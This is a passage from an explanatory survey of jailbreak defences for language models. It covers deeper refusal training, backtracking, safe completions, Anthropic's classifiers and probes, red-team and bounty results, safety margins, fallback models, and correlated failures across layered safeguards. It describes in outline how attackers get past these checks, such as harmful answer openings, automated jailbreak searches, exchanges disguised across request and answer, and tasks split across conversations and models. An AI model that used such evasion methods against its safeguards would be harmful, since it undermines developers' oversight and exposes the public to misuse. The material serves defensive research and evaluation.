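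A model that gives in sometimes corrects itself later in the same conversation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents decided whether to follow a regulation and then received a neutral request to double-check. Compliant answers stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time, and answers that had broken the rule often became compliant. One model, GLM, instead kept its violations and abandoned some of its correct answers. The test covered only workplace rules and mild questioning, and an attacker is unlikely to ask a model to reconsider its help.

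Starting a new conversation removes the effect of any earlier concession or refusal. This limits the value of the 6.6% figure, because an attacker who meets an early refusal can start again.

### Recovering partway through an answer

One repair is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, they put up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. When they later began the Llama model's answer with five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1% without this training. With 40 tokens, the rate was 4.5%, down from 57.0%. The gain was smaller against an automated search for jailbreak text, which succeeded 19.0% of the time on one benchmark, down from 65.6%.

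Deeper training helps most against the kind of attack it covers. Lyu and colleagues retrained the same Llama model with Qi's method and found that attacks using 25 harmful tokens succeeded 3.8% of the time at the opening of the answer but 18.4% of the time in the middle. They then trained on harmful passages at many positions, choosing the ones from which the model had the most trouble recovering. The success rate of mid-answer attacks fell to 2.7%, while that of attacks on the opening rose to 6.5%. Other designs also shift the effect of training away from the first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces safety training in stages, and its measure of how strongly a model suppresses harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request before answering, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

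Another approach lets the model take back what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset signal after an unsafe beginning. The software discards everything before the signal, and the user receives only the answer that follows. Compared with similar training without backtracking, this reduced unsafe answers on 1,033 harmful prompts from 5.2% to 1.5% for a Llama model and from 10.8% to 6.1% for a smaller Gemma model. On these prompts, the first useful word arrived about a second later and the system's useful output fell by about 12%. In ordinary use, the models almost never backtracked.

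Zhang and colleagues also built an attack to prevent the reset signal and ran it for up to an hour per prompt on a high-end chip. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded.

| Attack | Llama, standard training | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, standard training | Gemma, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening supplied | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| Automated search for jailbreak text | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
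| Search designed to prevent backtracking | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| Automated rewriting of human-style jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

The specially designed attack did worse than an existing one that rewrites human-style jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the existing attack's long prompts were unlike anything in the training data, and that backtracking, like refusal, struggles with unfamiliar prompts. An attacker needs only one unsafe answer, so repeated sampling can also succeed without a jailbreak. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt, the backtracking Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts, compared with 66% without backtracking.

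Discarding a whole answer is wasteful when only one passage is harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete only the harmful passage and continue from there. A second model judged each answer during training. A successful correction earned the full reward of 1, an unnecessary deletion received a penalty of 0.5, and a violation left in place received a penalty of 1. A service that displays answers as the model writes them would have to hold back a little text so that the model can delete harmful passages before the user sees them.

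In Gemma and Llama models, the success rate of plainly harmful requests fell from 24–28% to 1% or 2%. For jailbreak text found by automated search, the rate fell from 65.6% to 4.7%, and it stayed there when the search was also designed to suppress the deletion signal. Training took about 800 hours of chip time per model, and the models had at most nine billion parameters.

When Sel and colleagues stopped a trained model from producing the deletion signal, attack success on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the original model's 24%. Most of the added safety therefore depended on that one signal. The search failed to suppress it, but a better attack might, and the repair would then fail almost completely.

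The same idea applies to the chain of reasoning that many newer models write before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains models to correct their reasoning when it starts from harmful premises. When attackers controlled the entire chain of reasoning, these models scored 35.4% higher on safety than models with comparable training. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model on its own unsafe reasoning and finds that the model then reaches a safe answer more often after its reasoning has gone wrong.

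### Making the remaining errors less severe

Recovery lowers the number of harmful answers, while OpenAI's safe-completion training is also meant to make each one less harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) begins with a failure of OpenAI's older model o3. The model gave full technical details for igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused outright when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI had trained it to respond according to the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise.

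Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the reward stage,

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Partial help therefore becomes the best choice when full help would be unsafe. Minor violations lose only part of the reward, so the training pushes hardest against the worst ones.

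OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the answers that graders marked unsafe, 42.7% of o3's were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. On the biological prompts the pair were equally safe, but the safe-completion model was more helpful by about half a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers compared the pair on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe a third less often. The automated graders found one small regression, on openly malicious requests about illicit activity, which Yuan and colleagues think consists mostly of less serious failures.

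In the expected-loss formula, safe completions reduce the direct harm of a breach, which graceful degradation alone does not. They should matter most where a single full answer could be catastrophic. It is less clear how well the gain holds up against a determined attacker, because the main evaluation used about 9,000 prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Partial answers can also leak harmful information. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3,312 adversarial prompts, and 22.6% succeeded under pass-or-fail scoring. With a score that gave weight to partial leaks, the figure was 52.7%, and GPT-5 did worse than Claude despite its safe-completion training. A patient attacker might be able to combine several such fragments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and safer alternatives.

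### Retraining after a breach

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can add it to the training data, usually with little measured loss of general ability. After Qi and colleagues deepened their Llama model's refusals, it won 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model on ordinary instructions, down from 51.8%. Sel and colleagues' Gemma model scored 70.7% on a test of general knowledge, up from 70.6%, and 35.6% on advanced mathematics, up from 35.4%.

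Keeping the repair in place is harder, because later training for an unrelated purpose can undo it. When Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama model to summarise dialogues, using harmless data, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting how far training could shift the probabilities of the first few tokens kept the rate to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well. On mathematics, the limit reduced the share of correct answers from 41.7% to 37.4%, although a Gemma model lost no accuracy. The limit protects the opening words of an answer, so it preserves shallow refusal without making it deeper.

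New generations of a model can also regress. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The resulting attacks drew harmful answers 21.3% of the time in the first generation, 19.0% in the second, 33.7% in the third and 12.3% in the fourth. The changes also varied by topic. Between the third and fourth generations, the success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%. For misinformation requests, it rose from 17% in the second generation to 80% in the third, and was still 53% in the fourth.

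Old attacks succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on other generations, whereas the DeepSeek jailbreak worked unchanged on the next model. The difference may arise because Mitra's search fitted each attack closely to one model. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few for statistical significance, and a second automated judge confirmed just 74% of a sample of answers that the first had labelled harmful. But the third generation came out worst in every run. It was the first Gemma generation to handle images, and Mitra suspects that this change disturbed the earlier safety training.

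A developer who tested the third generation only by replaying attacks fitted to the other generations could easily have missed the regression, because between 4.5% and 6.7% of those attacks would have succeeded. The regression did show up when Mitra sent each model 400 standard harmful requests without searching for jailbreaks. The third generation gave harmful answers to 11.3% of them, and each of the others to about 5%.

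## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

To repair refusal training, a developer has to change the model, and a later version may lose the repair. A classifier is easier to replace. It runs alongside the model on the developer's servers, so one update reaches every user at once without changing the model's weights. Like a bank card, it can be replaced easily after a breach, but all users share the same classifier, much as all DVDs shared the same unlock keys.

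### From written rules to a block

Anthropic says it builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a constitution, a list of rules separating content to block from content to allow. A language model then generates example conversations of both kinds. Anthropic trains a classifier, itself a small language model, on these examples to give high scores to conversations that break the rules. The system blocks any conversation that scores above a threshold Anthropic chooses.

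A low threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Even a tiny error rate can make wrong blocks outnumber correct ones, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with weapons. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the others. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones, so more than nine blocks in ten are false positives.

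The first version, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce both figures and fix a weakness in the design. The older system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and an answer can look harmless to a classifier that does not have the question. Red-teamers at Anthropic and elsewhere had learned to disguise harmful exchanges so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

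The jailbreak tax varied widely between disguises. One disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the request first and then scores each new stretch of the answer together with everything before it, so it can stop an answer partway through. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team next tried a two-stage version. A classifier about a third of the size checked all the traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the full-sized one.

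### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

The production version, published in January 2026, replaces the small first classifier with a probe, which detects signs of harm that often remain in a model's internal activity after a jailbreak. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Since the model has already computed the activity, the probe requires almost no extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger the probe.

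The probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. That classifier scores the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If an exchange scores 3 on the probe and −2 on the classifier, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, and the exchange goes through if the threshold is 1. Combining the two works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes.

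Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. That 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on wrongful ones.

If the probe flags a harmless request, the only consequence is usually a second check by the stronger classifier. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious because the exchange never reaches that classifier, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe gets past both stages.

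OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar design, in which classifiers use the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse. OpenAI added these classifiers with GPT-5.6.

### Four rounds of red-teaming

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack each of its four systems with a set of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer would. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to at least six of the eight questions.

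| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

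Four of the 13 attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. None of the five attacks on the two-stage version got answers that detailed to every question. Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover and did not work on all eight questions.

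The fall in the discovery rate is encouraging, but the last drop is based on very few vulnerabilities. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is firmer evidence that scoring the request and answer together helps. However, the classifiers guarded different Claude models in different rounds, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments after the second round.

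The results also depend on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's clean record on that system therefore partly reflects who took part.

### What experts can still break

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported that an automated search defeated Anthropic's deployed classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. The search raised many flags, but the accounts it used were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, the flags would probably have led to a ban before the search finished. A classifier can therefore give useful warning of an attack even if the attack would eventually get past it.

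Newer safeguards have held up better against that technique, at least for a few days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, mostly on a Claude Opus 4.8 model with very similar cyber safeguards. After about five days with the technique, the testers had obtained some individual answers but no universal jailbreak. Another strategy did produce a working attack on a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The testers had developed that strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and spent five days adapting it to the launch version. Updating a classifier can therefore make an attacker redo some work without making the old attack useless.

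The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies leads the red team, tracks how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes one model that took ten minutes and another that took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Times still varied widely between companies, and Davies said that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

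The Institute's results from 2026 do not show another jump of that size. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what was probably the same exercise and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns.

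The results for Claude Fable 5 in June were more mixed. Within a few hours, the Institute's team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but by the model's release they still could not reliably get it to finish a long task. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and whether they did depends on which result one counts. The Institute warned against comparing its times for Fable 5 with those for other models because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

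People with less specialised tools did much worse. By 5 June, a public bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks. They could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could do both but completed only 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

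Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports about 74 hours of testing by Trajectory Labs. The testers sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions, however, they partly succeeded by splitting a task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying critical steps. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time is unlikely to recognise a task spread over several conversations and two models.

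### Safety margins

A developer can set the threshold so low that the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Users experience it as unreasonable refusals, but because of it, a small jailbreak may give access only to content that was never very dangerous.

A simplified model shows how the protection works. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at or above a threshold *t*. Harmful requests score at least *h*, and a jailbreak lowers every score by *d*. The jailbreak lets a harmful request through only if

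*d* > *h* − *t*,

where *h* − *t* is the width of the margin. With *h* at 80 and *t* at 50, the margin is 30 points wide. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 frees requests that used to score between 50 and 70, none of them harmful. One that lowers scores by 40 frees everything that used to score below 90, including some harmful requests.

The margin therefore helps the classifier degrade gracefully after a small breach but offers no special protection against a large one. The model also assumes that every jailbreak lowers scores evenly. A good disguise might lower a single dangerous request's score from 95 to 5, and no practical margin would catch it.

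Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk activities that attackers and security professionals share, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They allow many low-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other available tools can already find, but block a large fraction of them as part of the margin. They also mistakenly block some benign requests, such as debugging.

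A jailbreak tested this arrangement within days of Fable 5's launch. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These comparisons are good evidence that this breach gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what other people might have achieved with the technique. The US government took the report seriously enough to impose export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model.

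By the end of June, less than three weeks later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which made the service somewhat worse for people who had nothing to do with the attack.

### Falling back to a weaker model

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets an answer. On most interfaces, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch).

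The fallback changes how cautious a developer can reasonably be. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *F* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *H* the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If *H* is 999 times *F*, the developer should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a decent answer from the weaker model cuts *F* to a tenth, the cut-off drops to about 0.01%. This fallback therefore makes a wide safety margin much easier to justify.

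It also matters how much weaker the second model is, because an attacker can still try to jailbreak it. In tests with safeguards off, Anthropic gave models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to write working exploits. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. On a different test, which asked models to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the danger from the first task but hardly any from the second.

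A newer fallback model gives users better answers but also gives attackers more help. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 wrote working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of trials. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, its cyber classifiers still sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 was available.

The switch can also come late in a long task. In one test of exploit-writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs by Fable 5, but only after an average of 27 turns. The attacker keeps whatever the stronger model has written by then, and a weaker model may be able to complete it.

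### The price of a wide margin in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it expected sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

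In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier. Staff rewrote its constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier misses few harmful requests, most of the earlier fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. These requests included questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

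Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, which makes Fable 5 unsuitable for much of the research and drug development that professional biologists do. Anthropic is building separate access routes for vetted researchers.

Narrowing a classifier can also weaken its protection, depending on how the developer does it. Retraining may lower the scores of harmless requests while harmful ones keep their high scores, in which case the protection is not weakened. Raising the threshold alone shrinks the margin. In the earlier example, moving *t* from 50 to 70 leaves a margin of only 10 points, so the jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 now lets through harmful requests that would otherwise score between 80 and 90. Anthropic said its update partly improved how well the classifier tells harmful and harmless requests apart, but also moved the boundary to let more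 through. It said the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, so it is unclear how much margin remains against a determined attacker.

The September update suggests that classifiers can block fewer harmless requests without becoming obviously easier to bypass. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, and Anthropic's automated attacker did about equally well against both. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of those tasks than Opus 5 because Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

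### If the classifier is off or misconfigured

Mythos 5 gives an idea of how much protection would remain without classifiers, since it is the same model as Fable 5 with the relevant classifiers relaxed. On a broad set of harmful requests in seven languages, sent without any jailbreak, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%. For such plain requests, the model's refusal training accounted for nearly all of the harmless responses.

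If losing a classifier left biological misuse no better protected than the other harms Davies described, an attacker would need about ten minutes instead of five hours. How much protection is lost depends on the model's own refusals, which have improved at some companies. OpenAI reports that, on its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the later Astra model refused 91.5%, so without a working classifier they would let through 41% and 8.5% of those attacks, respectively.

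A developer may also misconfigure a classifier in less obvious ways than switching it off, such as setting the wrong threshold or connecting it to one product and forgetting another. Probes add another risk because each one works with the internal numbers of a particular model. Anthropic had to train a separate probe for its public bounty on Opus 4.8. If a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe, the probe might go on producing scores that no longer mean much.

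Outside testing doesn't always show whether a repair works. According to Digital Watch, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the Institute reported its universal jailbreak for the model, but a configuration issue prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. The fix may have worked, but users and governments had no independent confirmation of it.

A two-stage design with a fallback can limit the damage when a part stops working. If the second classifier crashes, the service can treat everything the probe escalates as blocked. At the December 2025 rates, that would raise the share of blocked traffic from 0.05% to 5.5%, but those users would still get an answer from a weaker model, and the other 94.5% of traffic would be unaffected. If the probe fails, the service can send all traffic to the second classifier, which would then need about 18 times its usual capacity. If both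 fail, the service can use the weaker model for everyone until one of them is working again.

These measures depend on someone noticing the failure, and users are unlikely to complain about a classifier that blocks nothing. A developer that normally sees 500 refusals per million exchanges could set an alarm for a sudden drop, although a fault confined to one small product might barely change the total. Regularly sending known harmful test requests through every product would catch such a fault sooner.

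## Several safeguards in a row, and why they can fail together

Most leading AI services now use several safeguards, so that an attack must get past all of them. Engineers call this defence in depth. For example, if refusal training lets a harmful request through, a classifier may still stop the answer. Google DeepMind appeals to the idea in its plans for preventing misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

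Defence in depth is meant to reduce both the number of breaches and the loss from each one. If an attacker learns to fool one layer every time, the others should still stop most attacks while the developer repairs it. Both benefits depend on the layers failing for different reasons.

### How a shared weakness changes the sum

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the second layer misses 1% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, get past both. Out of a million attacks, 100 succeed, compared with 10,000 against a single layer.

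Multiplying the rates is correct only if the layers are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to miss an attack whether or not the first missed it. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are unlikely to be independent, since an attack unlike any of the examples may get past both.

Reliability engineers have a simple correction called the beta-factor model. A risk-assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes how it divides up each component's failures. A fraction *β* (beta) has a common cause that disables every component in the group at once, and the rest strike one component alone. For two layers that each miss a share *q* of attacks,

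share that gets through = *β* × *q* + ((1 − *β*) × *q*)².

If a tenth of each layer's failures share a cause, the share of attacks that get past both layers is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the rate for two independent layers. The table gives the number of successful attacks per million.

| Number of layers | No failures shared | A hundredth shared | A tenth shared |
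|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

When the layers share a tenth of their failures, a third layer adds little protection. It stops only 80 of the 1,081 attacks that beat two layers, because 1,000 of them use a weakness that the third layer also has. Cutting the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth stops 883 of the 1,081 without adding a layer.

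Using different components reduces the shared part, provided they differ deeply enough. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, suggests protection channels that rely on different physical measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. Nuclear plants do something similar when they drive some backup pumps with electric motors and others with turbines. But at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed on both kinds, according to the NRC handbook.

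The beta-factor model is crude because it ignores causes that defeat two layers out of three. Nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, but according to the handbook this one is still useful where data are scarce, as they are for AI safeguards. A bigger problem is that AI safeguards, unlike pumps, face adversaries. The 0.11% describes attacks drawn at random, but an attacker who finds one that works will use it again and may publish it. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how hard the first success is to find than to how many breaches follow.

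### Programs written apart that failed together

Some software engineers hoped to get independence by having several people write the same program separately, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, put each version through 200 acceptance tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

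The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and another 17 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. The mistakes seem to have come from the hard parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one program, and said that several versions might still be more reliable than one,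 but by less than the theory predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The programs were written in three languages by 23 models from several companies, and 48 of them passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

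Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in every possible set of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program had failed 10,469 tests, while the worst trio failed 419. That was also the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages. Voting apparently removed the mistakes that one program made alone but had almost no effect on the most common shared mistake, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

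The overlap may get worse as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research which found that different language models made more similar errors as they became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Many classifiers are language models, so buying a second one from another company may add less independence than it seems.

### How much AI safeguards overlap

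The most direct measurement comes from safeguards for AI agents, which can delete a database or publish a password in a single step. Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one judge let a dangerous action through, the other also did about half the time, which corresponds to a *β* of nearly one half in the beta-factor model. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and a judge, about what independence predicts.

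A layer's own accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to the system. Yang added rules written for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate by 20%. The full system did not improve, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught. Yang also took every group of three judges and counted how many of its misses another layer would stop. Across the four groups, the rules stopped 86 misses and the remaining judge stopped 22. The gap narrowed to 31 against 21 when Yang also counted passing a decision to a human as a success.

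Rules may fail independently of a judge and still be easy to defeat. Nobody was trying to beat the rules in this test, but an attacker who knows them can write an action that matches none. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from an area they weren't written for.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar benefit from variety in classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, with a smaller and a larger external classifier, which read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the smaller classifier's scores were less correlated with the probe's than with the larger classifier's.

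Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. The measured gain is probably slightly too high, because the team chose each score's weight using the same exchanges it used to measure success. The probe reads a different signal, which reduces shared failures, but it learned from labels that another Anthropic classifier had produced, so a mistake in those labels could still affect both.

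Two classifiers in a row don't always back each other up. In Anthropic's production system, the external classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. As a simplified example, suppose the two make separate decisions, the probe misses 1% of attacks, and the classifier misses 1% of those it receives. Then 1.99% of attacks get past the pair, almost twice as many as would get past a single layer that checked every exchange and missed 1%. Anthropic limits this problem by having the probe escalate far more traffic than the system finally blocks. The model's refusal training applies to every request, so it can still stop attacks that either classifier misses.

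### Seven layers that worked like one

Overlap is harder to measure when someone is attacking. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers facing the same input. If the layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then

share that gets through = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

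If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, the chance that both fail is again about 0.11%. A correlation that would look negligible in most research makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the layers were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around small open models and attacked each safeguard with software designed with knowledge of how it worked. On the main model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with no added safeguard. A separate classifier cut that to 3%, another layer cut it from 74% to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. Against this attack, the seven-layer system was close to a one-layer system. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time, so the classifier's effectiveness also depended on the kind of attack.

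The safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but this doesn't prove that they shared a flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. A developer could therefore reduce joint failures by training the model to refuse the easier requests more firmly.

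Two of the seven were probes. The one that read activity from the middle of the model separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the prompts that the software had adapted to it. This is a reason not to read too much into Anthropic's test on stored exchanges, where attackers could not respond to the probe. But Anthropic's probe read every layer of a much larger model, and the company's production system held up well against live red-teamers.

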